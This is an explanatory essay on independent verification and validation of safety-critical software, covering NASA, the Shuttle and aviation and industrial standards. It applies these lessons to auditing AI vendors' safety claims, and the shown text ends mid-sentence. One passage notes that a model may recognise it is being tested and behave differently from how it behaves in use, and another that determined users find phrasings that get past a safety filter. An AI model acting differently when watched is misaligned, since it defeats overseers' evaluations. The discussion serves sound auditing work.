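# Independent verification and validation, and what it teaches about checking AI vendors' safety claims

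## What are independent verification and validation, and what is an AI safety claim?

In independent verification and validation, an organisation other than a system's developer checks whether the system is correct and fit for its purpose. The practice grew up around American missile and spacecraft software, where one mistake could destroy a vehicle or kill its crew. Contracts and standards call the outside organisation an agent, assessor, auditor or evaluator, among other titles, and "checker" covers them all. The purchaser is the organisation that buys or licenses the system and bears the consequences of using it. Researchers now propose similar outside checks for AI developers, since a purchaser can rarely test their statements about safety alone.

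### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a product conforms to its specification. Validation means checking that the product does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it.

A product can pass verification and fail validation. For example, the specification for the controller of an infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, might say that after a loss of power the pump must resume the last rate a nurse entered. A tester cuts the power a thousand times and the pump resumes the right rate every time, so the controller passes verification. But nurses on the ward switch a pump off when they finish with one patient and wheel it to the next. The pump starts up at the old rate, and the new patient gets an overdose. The code follows the rule correctly, so finding the mistake in the rule itself requires validation, which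 here means watching how nurses use pumps.

*Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter of a 1993 National Research Council report on Space Shuttle software, defines the two terms similarly. Verification checks whether the software matches what its designers specified, and validation checks whether the system meets its operational goals. The Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, added that practitioners had stopped trying to separate the two and ran them as a single activity.

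Other sources use "validation" more loosely. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023), which the agency's own checkers follow, takes its definitions from a standard of the IEEE, a professional body of engineers. Verification there is about "building the software correctly", and validation is partly about whether the software will "solve the right problem". But the same entry also allows a weaker sense of validation, in which a system only has to satisfy its specified requirements. Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, define validation more narrowly still, as running the software and comparing the results with the specification. The pump would pass that test. A vendor can therefore truthfully call a product "validated" when nobody has looked at how people will use it, so a purchaser should ask what the vendor compared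 the product with.

NASA also gives its checkers three questions to keep in mind. Will the software do what it is supposed to do? Will it avoid doing what it is not supposed to do? Will it respond as expected under adverse conditions? A specification mostly lists things the software should do, so it helps least with the second question.

### Why a developer overlooks its own mistakes

Developers test their own products. Programmers run pieces of code as they write them, a test team runs the assembled system, and a quality assurance group checks that everyone followed the company's procedures. These checks find errors, but the same person often writes both the code and its test. If that person misreads a requirement, the code and the test will both reflect the misreading, and the test will pass.

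The National Research Council credited the "fresh viewpoint" of an outside team with catching subtle errors in requirements, design and code that development testing and quality reviews missed. The IEEE standard, as quoted by Arthur and Nance, attributes such oversights to people being "too close to the solution". Both judgements rest on experience rather than measurement, but the mechanism is plausible.

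Pressure of time and money makes developers' checks on their own work less reliable. Arthur and Nance point out that the quality assurance group and the developers report, at some level, to the same manager, who also answers for the budget and the delivery date. *Software Validation Study* (Brosius, 1973) gives an early look inside one developer, Autonetics, which wrote the onboard software for the Minuteman III nuclear missile. Brosius worked for Autonetics, and the Air Force paid for the study to find out how well the company's methods worked. Brosius went through engineers' files, interviewed them, listed about 40 significant changes and problems, and traced 13 of them from the original requirement to the delivered program. Brosius judged the testing of the program itself to be unstructured, undisciplined and only "marginally adequate" for current needs. It had sometimes missed errors,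 and the company relied heavily on later tests of the whole missile system. Brosius also noted considerable pressure to keep to the overall schedule. The study covers only one programme, and Brosius called the weapon highly successful, so it is evidence of weak developer testing but not of a disaster caused by it.

An independent checker is meant to do more than repeat the developer's tests. In *Software Verification and Validation*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, Wallace and Fujii (1989) describe checkers who rederive the program's algorithms from basic principles, calculate for themselves whether it will respond in time, and draw their own diagrams of its logic to find missing or mistaken requirements. Wallace and Fujii write that a fully independent group uses none of the quality assurance group's results or procedures. Such a group checking the pump would start with the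 patient and the ward, and only later reach the rule about power cuts.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The National Research Council called independence the most misunderstood feature of independent verification and validation, and distinguished three kinds.

Technical independence means that the checker uses its own people and, where feasible, its own analysis and tools. The people must have had no part in the development and must form their own understanding of the problem without influence from the developers. Separate tools matter because a faulty simulator or compiler can hide the same error from everyone who uses it. Building a second simulator is often too expensive, so sharing is common. The Council advised checkers who share a tool to run extra tests on it.

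Managerial independence means the checker decides what to examine, how and when, and reports without needing the developer's approval. The Council wanted findings to reach the developers and the managers of the whole system at the same time, which leaves the developers no chance to soften them first.

Financial independence means that someone other than the developer controls the checker's budget. Without it, a developer can stop an unwelcome check before it is finished by moving the money elsewhere.

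An organisation can have one kind of independence and lack another. The safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the director of the centre and not to the Shuttle programme, so the Council counted it as managerially independent. But part of its money for this work came from the Shuttle programme, so it was not financially independent. The Air Force told the Council that independence also had a drawback, because the farther a checker was from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings took to reach them. Buyers have settled on several ways of organising the checking, which balance independence and speed differently.

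### Origins in missile and space programmes

On 22 July 1962, an Atlas rocket carrying Mariner 1, the first American probe to Venus, veered off course, and a safety officer destroyed it less than five minutes after launch. According to NASA's *Mariner 1*, a guidance antenna was at fault, and someone had also left out the bar over a symbol in an equation, so the guidance program did not respond as planned. Wallace and Fujii write that this loss led the Air Force to require independent review of the guidance equations and software for all later mission-critical space launches, and they trace independent verification and validation to that decision. They wrongly date the accident to 1961 and blame a hyphen, so their account of what followed also deserves some caution. The Air Force's 1970 rule on certifying nuclear weapons software, the oldest standard they list, is a more reliable starting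 point. The Navy, the Army and the nuclear power industry had their own rules by the late 1980s.

NASA adopted independent verification and validation for its Shuttle software after the Challenger accident of 1986, although the accident was caused by a failed booster seal, not software. The National Research Council's *Independent Verification and Validation for Space Shuttle Flight Software* (1992) describes how this happened. In January 1988 an audit panel found that IBM, which wrote the Shuttle's software, was also carrying out the supposedly independent checks on it. A House committee pressed for a real separation in March, and in May NASA gave the job to 40 people at another company, Intermetrics. NASA's commitment was shallow. GAO's *Space Shuttle Software Development*, a 1991 report by the auditors of Congress, describes a NASA steering group on the subject that met only once. By 1992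 the Shuttle office had cut the 40 people to 24 and planned to end the contract to save $3.2 million a year, although the software cost well over $100 million a year to maintain. The Council advised against this because it judged the development process inadequate without the outside check. NASA dates its agency-wide programme to 1993, and in October of that year it opened a building for the programme in West Virginia with a skeleton staff. That facility took over management of the Shuttle work in 1997, according to Zelkowitz and Rus in *The Role of Independent Verification and Validation*.

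### Four kinds of AI safety claim

A safety claim is a vendor's statement that a system, a safeguard or a development process meets some standard of safety. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors verify such claims at the companies with the most capable AI systems, using secure access to unpublished information. They argue, for reasons the Shuttle panels would have recognized, that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They also argue that publishing more would not be enough, because many details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

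Brundage and colleagues group the risks by source: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour of the system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. A purchaser deciding what evidence to request needs to sort claims by type of statement instead, because a claim about a frequency requires quite different evidence from a claim about a procedure. Suppose a hospital wants to license an AI assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages, and the vendor makes four kinds of claims.

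The claim "fewer than one draft in 10,000 contains a dangerous dosing error" describes how often a behaviour occurs, and it means little until the vendor says which drafts it covers. Checking it requires someone competent to judge each draft and a large sample from the hospital's operating conditions, meaning the range and frequency of inputs, users and surroundings that the system meets in real use. If the hospital treats children, test messages from adults won't support the claim, however many there are. If errors occur independently at a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing *n* clean drafts in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in 10,000, that chance drops to 5% only when *n* reaches about 30,000, so the hospital needs about that many clean drafts to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. After reading 1,000 clean drafts, it can say with the same confidence only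 that the rate is below about one in 330.

A claim that a model can do something is easier to check than a claim that it cannot. If the vendor says that the assistant can read medication lists in Spanish, the hospital can give it a few hundred lists that the vendor has never seen and count the mistakes. If the vendor says that the underlying model cannot break into a computer network without human help, a failed attempt proves little, because the tester may have lacked skill or given up early. Evidence that a model cannot do something has to include a record of how hard capable people tried, with what tools and over how many attempts. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, a problem that pump testers never faced. This is known as test awareness, and it can make the model's behaviour in the test a poor guide to its behaviour in use. It also weakens evidence about how often the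 model behaves in a particular way.

A vendor might claim that a filter stops the assistant from explaining how to take a fatal overdose. The filter can only work if it is present, and Brundage and colleagues list the presence of safeguards among the things users and insurers need a reliable way to verify. The hospital would want confirmation that the filter is running in the version it receives. It also needs results from people who tried to get round the filter, because a determined person will pick the one phrasing in a thousand that gets through, and a month of ordinary messages may never contain it. Finally, it needs to know how often the filter blocks a nurse with a legitimate question about maximum doses.

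The last claim is that the vendor's safety team tested this version for two weeks before release and had the power to stop the release. The evidence for this is familiar to any auditor: dated records, staff interviews, and proof that the version tested is the version on sale. This is probably the easiest kind of claim to check, but it gives the least support for concluding that the product is safe. The National Research Council warned that reviewing the development process alone, without a detailed technical review of the product, does not guarantee a good product. It still saw value in reviewing the process, because an exhaustive review of the product costs too much.

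Vendors' statements often blur these kinds of claims. For example, a vendor that says "We rigorously test our models for dangerous capabilities" is claiming only to have run some tests, though the sentence sounds like a claim about what the models cannot do.

### The missing specification

A checker verifies one of the hospital's four claims by treating it as a very small specification and checking whether the product or the process matches it. This can work well for the claim being checked, but the vendor chose what to claim, and the claims cover only a small part of what the assistant will do.

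Checkers of conventional software have much more to start from than checkers of AI models. In Wallace and Fujii's minimum set of tasks, the checker traces the requirements back to the original concept, the design back to the requirements, and the code back to the design, to ensure that every part of the program serves a purpose and every requirement is implemented. Developers train a general-purpose AI model on data rather than writing it rule by rule, so there is no line of code to compare with a requirement. The IEEE standard that NASA follows also calls for examining whether the system is correct under each possible variation in conditions. Engineers can at least try to list those variations for a pump, but a language model accepts any text from anyone, and for most of that text nobody has written down what the right output would be.

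An AI model comes with only a partial specification, made up of some things the model must refuse, some uses the vendor permits, and scores on some named tests. It also goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or the software around it, or as people start using it differently. The hospital can fill part of the gap by writing down what a good reply to a patient looks like. It is then responsible for getting that specification right, and a specification can look reasonable and still be wrong, as the rule about power cuts was.

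## How do buyers of safety-critical software separate the checker from the developer?

A buyer who wants an independent check must decide who employs the checker, who directs its work and who pays for it. In 1993 the National Research Council described four arrangements then in use. One involves a prime integrator, the organisation that manages the whole hardware and software system. This can be the customer or a contractor the customer hires.

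| Form | Who employs the checker | Who directs the checker | Who pays | Independence that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | An outside company, or another part of the customer's organisation | A part of the customer's organisation that does not run the development | The customer, from money the developers' managers do not control | Technical, managerial and financial |
| Modified | A company other than the developer | The office of the prime integrator that also directs the developers | The same office | Some technical, some managerial |
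| Internal | The company that develops the software | Managers at a different level from the developers' managers | The company | Some technical, some managerial |
| Embedded | The company that develops the software | Managers at the same level as the developers' managers | The company | None, strictly speaking |

The classical form suits systems in which a software error could kill people, end a mission or cause a large social or financial loss. The Navy used it for its Trident missile submarines, where one naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it. Both laboratories belonged to the Navy, which shows that a purchaser can get all three kinds of independence without hiring an outside company. The purchaser needs a second group whose orders and money come from people who do not run the development.

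The Space Shuttle programme combined two weaker forms of separation. Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology worked in the modified form. They were separate firms but reported to NASA at the same level as the developers. This affected what they examined. Intermetrics concentrated on the software for ascent and descent, and turned to other parts only after the programme had identified them as pressing. The Shuttle office also controlled their funding, which let it cut the team so sharply. The second form was an internal team at IBM, which checked the programmers' work but reported to a different part of the company.

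An internal team costs less because it already knows the system. But it shares the developers' employer and culture, which the Council thought left it vulnerable to errors of omission. An embedded team uses the developers' checklists and attends the same reviews. Any independence it has comes from the "diligence and integrity" of its members.

The names are a poor guide to which form a programme uses. NASA applied "embedded" to its entire development process, including reviews by its own offices, which the Council found very confusing. NASA headquarters also defined independent checking as work by an organisation that neither developed nor acquired the software. The second naval laboratory would not have met that definition, although the Council treated the laboratory as the model of the classical form.

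### One NASA engagement, step by step

NASA's present arrangement is closer to the classical form than the Shuttle's was. According to Whitman and Starn's *Adaptive Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Reduces Risk of Software Impacting Safety*, the agency's checking facility in West Virginia belongs administratively to the Goddard Space Flight Center and takes guidance from the headquarters safety office. About 100 of its people check six development efforts for Artemis, the programme to return astronauts to the Moon. Whitman and Starn both work for SAIC, a contractor involved in this checking, so theirs is an insider's account.

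NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, a page of the agency's software handbook, requires independent checking for projects that carry people, cost more than $1 billion over their lives or contain significant radioactive material. It also requires checking for many projects costing between $250 million and $1 billion, and for some cheaper ones of high priority, if NASA has put the payload in one of its two least risk-tolerant classes. The head of a mission directorate, the part of NASA that runs a family of missions, can add others. The agency's safety chief used to hold that power, and *Adaptive IV&V for Increasingly Complex Software Systems* (Deadrick, 2022), a set of slides by the checking programme's director, still assigns it to the safety chief. The change moved this decision from the safety office to the people responsible for flying the missions, though the safety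 chief still considers requests for exemption, according to NASA.

When a project qualifies for checking but the central checking budget cannot cover it, the project must pay for the checking itself or obtain a waiver. Paying is plainly better than going without, but it gives the managers whose software is being checked control over the checker's funding.

NASA's *IV&V Surveillance* points out that developers outnumber the checkers by orders of magnitude, so the checkers cannot look at everything. They therefore rank the software by risk, in the two phases described in NASA's *IV&V Project Execution Plan*. First they list what the mission must be able to do and score each capability for the impact and likelihood of a failure. Then they score each piece of software those capabilities depend on. They also search the records of similar past missions, because a project that reuses old software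 can inherit its faults.

The ranking informs a written plan, which the checkers negotiate with the project. NASA's standard helps protect their managerial independence by leaving the choices to them, and a safety official must agree to the plan. But a project manager with a tight schedule can still use the negotiation to argue for less checking. The plan must also record the checkers' rights to see proprietary and classified information, so that a supplier cannot unexpectedly object on confidentiality grounds halfway through the work.

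Next, the checkers turn the top-ranked risks into claims they would like to be able to make once the analysis is complete. One example from Whitman and Starn is that the thermal control system will prevent a runaway heater from damaging sensitive instruments. They split this claim into two parts. The first is that the design has a thermostat, or that even a runaway heater would stay below the thermal limits. The second is that the project's own tests check whether the system detects a runaway heater, isolates it and recovers.

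Following that heater through NASA's 2023 procedure gives a fair idea of the daily work:

- Requirements. The checkers read the requirements as a set, since a gap rarely shows in any single one. For the heater, they might ask whether any requirement covers a temperature sensor stuck at a low reading. They also look for lower-level requirements that add functions nobody asked for.
- Design. They check that every requirement has a place in the design, and that the design can still control the hazard when a part fails. If the thermostat and the alarm both rely on the stuck sensor, it can't.
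- Code. They compare the code with the design, partly with analysis tools, and look for anything it does beyond what the design calls for.
- Tests. They ask whether the planned inputs fairly represent everything the software could receive, including boundary values, rare and invalid inputs, and inputs linked to known hazards. They also ask whether the simulator is accurate enough to trust.

Much of this work is analysis of other people's documents, code and test plans. The Artemis checkers have also built their own simulator, which models the rocket, the crew capsule and the ground systems together. They can inject faults and see how the combined software responds, which the separate development programmes might each miss. This is a notable investment in technical independence, because the Shuttle panel thought a second simulator was often impractical.

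The plan changes as the work goes on. When an area proves safer than expected, the checkers move to a riskier one, a practice they call "follow the risk". To decide when to move, they estimate three quantities. Inherent confidence is how far they would trust the software without any independent checking, judging by the developer's standards and procedures and the quality of its products. Target confidence is how much trust the mission needs. The gap between them is the confidence that the checkers have to supply:

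required confidence = target confidence − inherent confidence

In a hypothetical case, if the target is 0.9 and inherent confidence is 0.7, the checkers must close a gap of 0.2. They combine the evidence using Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical method that separates disbelief in a claim from uncertainty about it. Whitman and Starn warn that the result is not a success or failure rate. The method also requires no independent analysis if inherent confidence already reaches the target, so a developer with impressive procedures can receive less scrutiny. This is risky unless good procedures reliably produce good software.

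A checker who finds a defect records it in a technical issue memorandum with a severity rating. If the rating is one of the two most severe, the checker's colleagues do an extra review before the memorandum goes to the project. This takes some time, but a false alarm at the top grade would make the next one easier to dismiss. The checkers don't need the developer's approval to send the memorandum. If they find no definite defect but the software might still fall short, they record a risk instead.

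Under NASA's *IV&V Submitted Issues and Risks*, the project manager must then respond to every issue, and each issue is tracked until it closes. The manager can fix the problem, reduce it, or overrule the checkers and leave it unfixed with a recorded justification. For small projects, NASA suggests acknowledging an issue within one to three business days and telling the checkers whether the project accepts, defers or rejects it. Before closing an issue, the project should either verify that the correction works and confirm with the checkers that it satisfies them, or document the remaining risk.

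If a project is slow to deal with findings, its software assurance staff take the matter up their own chain of command. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, from 2008, also describes a formal route for dissent, in which the parties first try to resolve the disagreement and then take it to the next level of management. Even a failed attempt is useful, because it gives the manager at that level a clear statement of the dispute.

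At each major review, the checkers report the severe issues, say whether the project's documents meet the criteria for moving on, and recommend what to do, but managers make the decision. Kress, Bordelon and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Certification Approach for NASA's Space Launch System*, describe how this worked for the Artemis rocket near launch. The process was meant to affirm that the vehicle was ready and to communicate the remaining risk to safety and mission success. Whenever a waiver or an unmet requirement weakened the control on a hazard, engineers reassessed the risk, and more serious risks had to be accepted at higher levels. A board under the rocket's programme manager then signed the record. An unfixed software defect would presumably reach such a board as part of a hazard's remaining risk. If the checkers don't explain in their memorandum what the defect could do to the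 vehicle, the people deciding on the launch may never learn why it mattered.

NASA sometimes lets the developer select and hire the checker. The agency considers this a concern because the checker's contract is then with the developer, which makes it harder for NASA to learn what the checker found. The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with NASA's rule that checkers must be financially independent and have no apparent conflict of interest. NASA's remedy is a surveillance team that attends meetings between the developer and the checker, reads the checking plan and asks for the findings. The team does not normally analyse the software itself, though it may do so if the checker's analysis looks systematically weak. It can establish that checking is happening and that the right people see the results, but it is less likely to notice a fault that the checker never looked for.

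### Raising independence with the stakes

Choosing whole projects for checking by their cost and whether they carry a crew is a coarse way to match checks to risks, because a crewed spacecraft also contains software that could fail without hurting anyone. IEEE's *System, Software, and Hardware Verification and Validation* (2016), which engineers know as IEEE 1012, makes finer distinctions. It grades systems into four integrity levels by how bad a failure would be, and lists the minimum checking tasks for each level.

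In the standard's sample scheme, level 4 is for functions whose failure would have catastrophic consequences, and level 1 is for those whose failure would have negligible ones. The levels also reflect likelihood, so a function whose failure would be catastrophic but could arise only in rare conditions may drop to level 3. A component's level determines the minimum tasks the checkers must perform on it, which include hazard analysis only at levels 3 and 4. According to an annex, level 4 systems generally need the classical form of organisation, and the modified form is appropriate at level 3.

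Fixing the tasks in advance guards against a failure that the National Research Council described. The Council thought the amount of checking should depend on what the product needs, and should grow when changes are large and deadlines critical. In practice it often depended on the money available, and tight deadlines and budgets could push managers to cut checking just when they should have added more. A manager can still cut a task that the standard lists, but everyone can see which task was cut. Quiet pressure to reduce checking is most likely to affect the grading, since moving a component from level 3 to level 2 removes several tasks at once.

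Aviation, industry and car-making each have a standard that says how independent a check must be at each grade.

Aviation regulators generally accept DO-178C as the standard for software on aircraft. It has five levels, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. At Levels A and B, for example, someone other than the programmer must check that the source code complies with the detailed requirements behind it. At Level C the programmer may do this check, and Level D does not require it. Level A requires the checker to be separate from the developer for 30 of its 71 objectives, compared with 18 of 69 at Level B, 5 of 62 at Level C and 2 of 26 at Level D. The checker can be a colleague on the same project.

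IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in industry, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure climbs too high. It has four safety levels, with 4 the strictest, and requires someone to assess whether the system is as safe as it needs to be. The assessor must be an independent person at level 1, an independent person or department at level 2, an independent department or organisation at level 3, and an independent organisation at level 4. At levels 2 and 3, the stricter option applies if the design is new or complex, or if the developer lacks experience with similar designs.

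Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, engineers grade each hazard from A up to D by how badly it could hurt people, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could control it. The grade determines whether the standard requires an overall safety assessment and how independent the assessor must be. The standard doesn't require an assessment at grade A and only recommends one at grade B. At grade C, the assessor must have a different direct superior from the team that did the work. At grade D, the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and the authority to release the product.

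DO-178C requires independence for dozens of separate checks, while IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 apply the requirements above to one overall judgement. Neither approach gives the customer the right to choose the checker or control its budget. Even the "independent organisation" in IEC 61508 can belong to the developer's own company if its management and resources are separate enough. In the Council's terms, a supplier can therefore satisfy all three standards with a strong internal form. A regulator also reviews aircraft makers' evidence, which partly makes up for this. But a supplier that truthfully says its software passed "independent verification" at Level A may mean only that a colleague of the developer read the code.

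California uses a similar idea for ordinary government computing. The California Department of General Services' *Independent Verification and Validation* (2017) sets out the rule for state IT projects large enough to need reporting. The state's technology department rates each project's criticality as low, medium or high. Medium and high projects must have independent checking from their start date or earlier until they end, and officials can order it for low ones. The IEEE 1012 standard guides the checking.

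Under the rule, if a department belongs to a larger state agency, the checker must report to the agency's chief information officer. The same vendor may not provide both the checking and the project oversight, so that no company reviews its own advice. The state also supplies a standard statement of work for hiring checkers, and a project needs the technology department's approval to change it, which prevents the project from quietly writing a weaker contract.

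The rule is weaker on what the checker has to find out. It first says that checking should ensure that a system fulfils its intended purpose, but then defines validation as testing whether the software satisfies its specified requirements. The infusion pump would have passed under that narrow definition. A benefits system could meet every written requirement and still confuse the people applying for benefits, and even a checker with a perfect reporting line might not consider it part of the job to look for that problem.

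### Distance and speed

The Air Force based its warning that a distant checker's findings arrive late on experience, not measurement. Late findings are harder to act on because developers base the design on the requirements, then write code and tests based on that design. If a checker notices in the first month that no requirement covers the heater's stuck sensor, somebody adds a sentence. If the checker notices in the tenth month, the developers have to reopen the design, rewrite code and repeat tests, so the project manager has a much stronger reason to accept the risk instead. NASA's standard likewise says that checking is most effective when its results keep pace with development, and that fixing a defect costs more once the project has formally adopted the faulty document.

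A checker kept separate from the developers also knows less about the project. It works from documents that may be out of date, and can spend weeks analysing a design the developers have already abandoned. NASA wants its checkers in technical meetings partly so they hear about changes that could affect their later work.

There is a good case for going further and putting checkers among the developers. The Council wrote that the greatest value of checking lies in the interaction between the two groups, and warned against judging a checker only by the number of faults it reports. The Air Force believed that the mere presence of a capable team gave developers a strong incentive to work carefully. The Aerospace Corporation advises the US government on space launches, and its magazine, Crosslink, describes a mission assurance team that works alongside contractors every day. The magazine credits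 this contact with giving the team a strong understanding of the work. This is the organisation's view of its own team, but one of the team's examples is a constantly changing standard for defects in a rocket motor, which would be very hard to judge from a quarterly report.

The Council objected that people who work together come to think alike. An embedded team faces pressure from its peers and may approve a faulty group decision without realising it. It might raise small problems quickly but miss a large one that everyone on the project has stopped noticing.

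I think the two sides are partly talking about different kinds of distance. The Air Force's delay came from distance from the daily work. A checker can sit in the developers' meetings every week while someone other than the developer pays its salary and receives its reports. The Council already assumed a close working relationship like this in its classical form. IEEE 1012 describes another form, "integrated", for purchasers who want fast feedback. An integrated checker works side by side with the developers and keeps its managerial and financial independence, but loses some technical independence.

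That problem is harder to avoid. A checker who hears the designer explain the heater control before studying it will tend to see it as the designer does. NASA's checkers partly guard against this by spending the first part of an engagement building and writing down their own understanding of the mission and the system. They can later compare the software with that account as well as with the developer's explanation. But they build the account largely from the project's own concept studies and plans, so it can repeat false assumptions in those documents.

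## Does independent checking find faults that developers miss?

Independent checkers nearly always find something. In the mid-2000s, SpaceNews reported a count by Bill Jackson, then acting director of NASA's checking facility. In six years, its engineers had caught 248 software flaws that could have caused the loss of a mission, and possibly of lives. But the developers might have found many of those flaws themselves later. Measuring what the checkers added requires a comparison, either with similar projects that had no checker or with the faults that remained after the developers had finished looking. Few studies have one, and an early attempt at NASA produced results unfavorable to the checkers.

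### A trial that mostly failed

In the late 1970s, Computer Sciences Corporation wrote ground software for satellite operations at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The projects were small, and on average each took eight staff-years over 16 months and produced 57,000 lines of new code. The Software Engineering Laboratory, a group at Goddard that studied programming methods, recorded the hours the programmers worked and the errors they found.

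For two projects that began in October 1979, the laboratory added a separate checking team. The team checked the requirements and design, ran its own system tests and reported everything it found, but did not make any fixes. In *Methodology Evaluation*, a talk at a NASA workshop in December 1981, Page compared these projects with two similar ones that had started the year before without such a team. Page used seven measures and specified what result on each would count as success. Several of the measures refer to acceptance testing, the final round of tests before the software goes to the people who will maintain and use it.

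| Measure | Success would have been | Result with a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements errors, as a share of errors recorded from the start of coding | A fall of 50% | A fall of 84% to 90% |
| Design errors involving several components, as a share of design errors | A fall of 50% | 26% and 23%, compared with 23% and 18% before |
| Relative cost of correcting an error after acceptance testing began | A fall of 20% to 25% | No change |
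| Share of project cost spent on system and acceptance testing | Less than the earlier projects, and ideally less than the usual 29% | 26.6% and 31.1%, both less than the earlier projects |
| Share of errors found after acceptance testing began | A fall of 50% | 15.6% and 17.5%, compared with 18.2% and 23.0% before |
| Errors per 1,000 lines once in use | Below the usual 0.5 to 0.6 | Above the usual rate on both projects |
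| Developers' effort per 1,000 lines | No more than the usual 1.7 staff-months | 2.2 staff-months |

Page scored this as one plus, five zeros and a double minus.

The plus for requirements errors looks real. The laboratory began recording errors only when coding started, so errors that the checkers caught during design never entered the records. Page expected successful checking to show up as fewer requirements errors left to find later. The share of requirements errors could also have fallen because other kinds of error became more common. One of the checked projects did have more errors before acceptance testing than one of the earlier projects (10.6 per 1,000 lines compared with 7.9), but that difference would cut the share by only about a quarter. Page also reported that the number of requirements errors had dropped, and that the projects had very few late surprises about what the software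 was supposed to do.

The checkers had much less effect on the design, perhaps because there were so few of them. The team averaged 1.1 full-time people and peaked at three. One person can read a set of requirements and ask what an ambiguous sentence means, but following the interactions among dozens of components takes much longer.

The result for software in use is less certain because the checked projects had been running for only five or six months, while the earlier ones had run for 25 and 14 months. More time would not have improved the score, since recorded errors can only accumulate. Page expected little change, because 95% to 100% of corrections in this setting came in the first six months.

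Cost was the worst result, with the two checked projects together costing about 85% more than the two earlier ones. That figure probably overstates the penalty. The developers' own effort was about 30% above the usual level, and the checkers added another 16% to 18% of the development effort, for a total of about 2.6 staff-months per 1,000 lines. This is about 50% above the usual 1.7, so the two earlier projects must have been unusually cheap. A 50% increase is still large for software that was no more reliable. Page had estimated that dealing with the checkers would take the developers about 10% more effort. The actual increase was three times that, though Page attributed some of it to other problems.

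Page gave several reasons not to generalise from this. It was the laboratory's first attempt at independent checking, and Page said "we made many mistakes". The developers and checkers competed for time on the same unreliable computers, and programmers lost 20% to 40% of their booked sessions to hardware failures and launch delays. The manager who oversaw both teams had twice as many complaints to settle. Page thought checking would pay for itself on ground software that took at least 10 to 12 staff-years, and on flight software that took five or six. These thresholds were predictions, since the laboratory had not yet tried independent checking on either kind of project.

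The checkers also worked for Computer Sciences Corporation, in a different part of the company from the developers. This is close to the internal form of checking, so the trial is weak evidence about checkers with a separate employer and budget. Page worked for the company too, and its developers had found the checkers a nuisance, which could have biased Page's verdict. The error counts and hours are less open to that bias. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, another paper on the laboratory's work, also reports that checking neither helped the process nor improved the product. It too compares two checked projects with two earlier ones, apparently the same four, so it should not count as a second failure.

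### Two groups with the same requirements

The main experimental evidence for independent checking comes from *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999), a study that NASA's Langley Research Center funded to evaluate a checking method used by the US Army. The researchers gave two groups of developers the same requirements and asked each to design, code and test the software. One group also had a team of independent checkers. In each phase, the researchers recorded the faults found and how long they took to remove.

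The group with the checkers detected errors a full phase earlier and needed half as much effort to remove them, according to Arthur, who led the experiment, and Nance. The checkers picked out ambiguous statements in the requirements and design before anyone built on them. The group also wrote much better documentation, which the researchers attributed to the checkers' constant oversight and their insistence that the developers deal with every anomaly. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), an earlier account of the work, reports that the finished program was substantially more robust when the researchers tested whether it operated correctly. So this experiment, unlike Page's trial, found a better finished product.

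The study's weakness is that it had only one group with checkers and one without. Even if the checkers contributed nothing, one group would have done better than the other, and there was an even chance that it would be the group with the checkers. The researchers' tests of statistical significance can't remove this problem. A large enough sample of faults can show that one group repaired its faults faster, but not whether the reason was the checkers, a more capable lead programmer or a simpler design. The fact that the same group won on several measures doesn't help much either, because a more capable group would probably win on all of them. If the researchers had used five pairs of groups and the checkers contributed nothing, the groups with checkers would have had only one chance in 32 of winning every time.

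*Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection* (1996) reports the same pattern from two groups, only one of which had checkers. It may be an early account of the same experiment. If it was a separate trial, luck alone would still produce both results one time in four.

It is also hard to separate the effect of independence from the effect of extra effort. Arthur and Nance write that both groups carried out verification and validation, and that only one did so independently. But the independent team was added to its group, so that group had more people looking for faults. Extra testers who reported to the development manager might have found as many faults. Separating the two effects would require a third group, with the same number of extra testers inside the development team.

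### What the Shuttle's checkers found

Project records cover far more faults than an experiment can, but nobody assigns checkers to projects at random. In *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness*, Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues (1997) reviewed the issue reports that Intermetrics had written while checking one piece of Shuttle software, which updated the vehicle's stored flight settings on launch day. They extracted 695 errors from 100 reports and noted the development phase in which the checkers had found each one.

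Overall, the checkers found 57% of the errors only during coding, which seems late for a team whose main advantage is supposed to be early detection. The timing differed sharply among the software's nine components. Five had a full set of requirements and design documents, written in the usual order, and the checkers found 88% of the errors in those components before coding began. For the other four, the developers had skipped some or all of those documents, and the checkers found only 25% of the errors before coding.

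The split is partly a matter of definition, because nobody can find an error in a design document that does not exist. Neal and colleagues also grouped the components this way only after seeing the uneven results and looking for an explanation. Still, the finding implies that a checker hired early can give early warnings only if the developer writes down what it intends to build in time for the checker to read it.

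Neal and colleagues also concluded that the checking had reduced the software's cost over its lifetime. Their data can't support this. They had no figures for cost or severity and inferred the savings from older studies of other projects. They counted only the errors the checkers found, so they could not tell how many of these the developers would have caught. They also saw it as a good sign that the checkers found just 18 errors during the last phase of testing. That could mean that few errors remained, but checkers who had stopped looking carefully would also have found few, and the data end before the software went into use. The checkers also helped produce the study. One of the four authors worked for Intermetrics, and the company's manager for the job decided which phase each report belonged to.

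Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), in *Defect evolution in a product line environment*, had the developer's records as well as the checkers', which brings them closer to the question of what developers miss. Between 1988 and mid-1999, the checkers filed 777 issue reports on the Shuttle's main and backup flight software. Of these, 613 concerned paperwork, programming style or other matters that the crew would never notice. The remaining 164 were more serious, and they ended in different ways:

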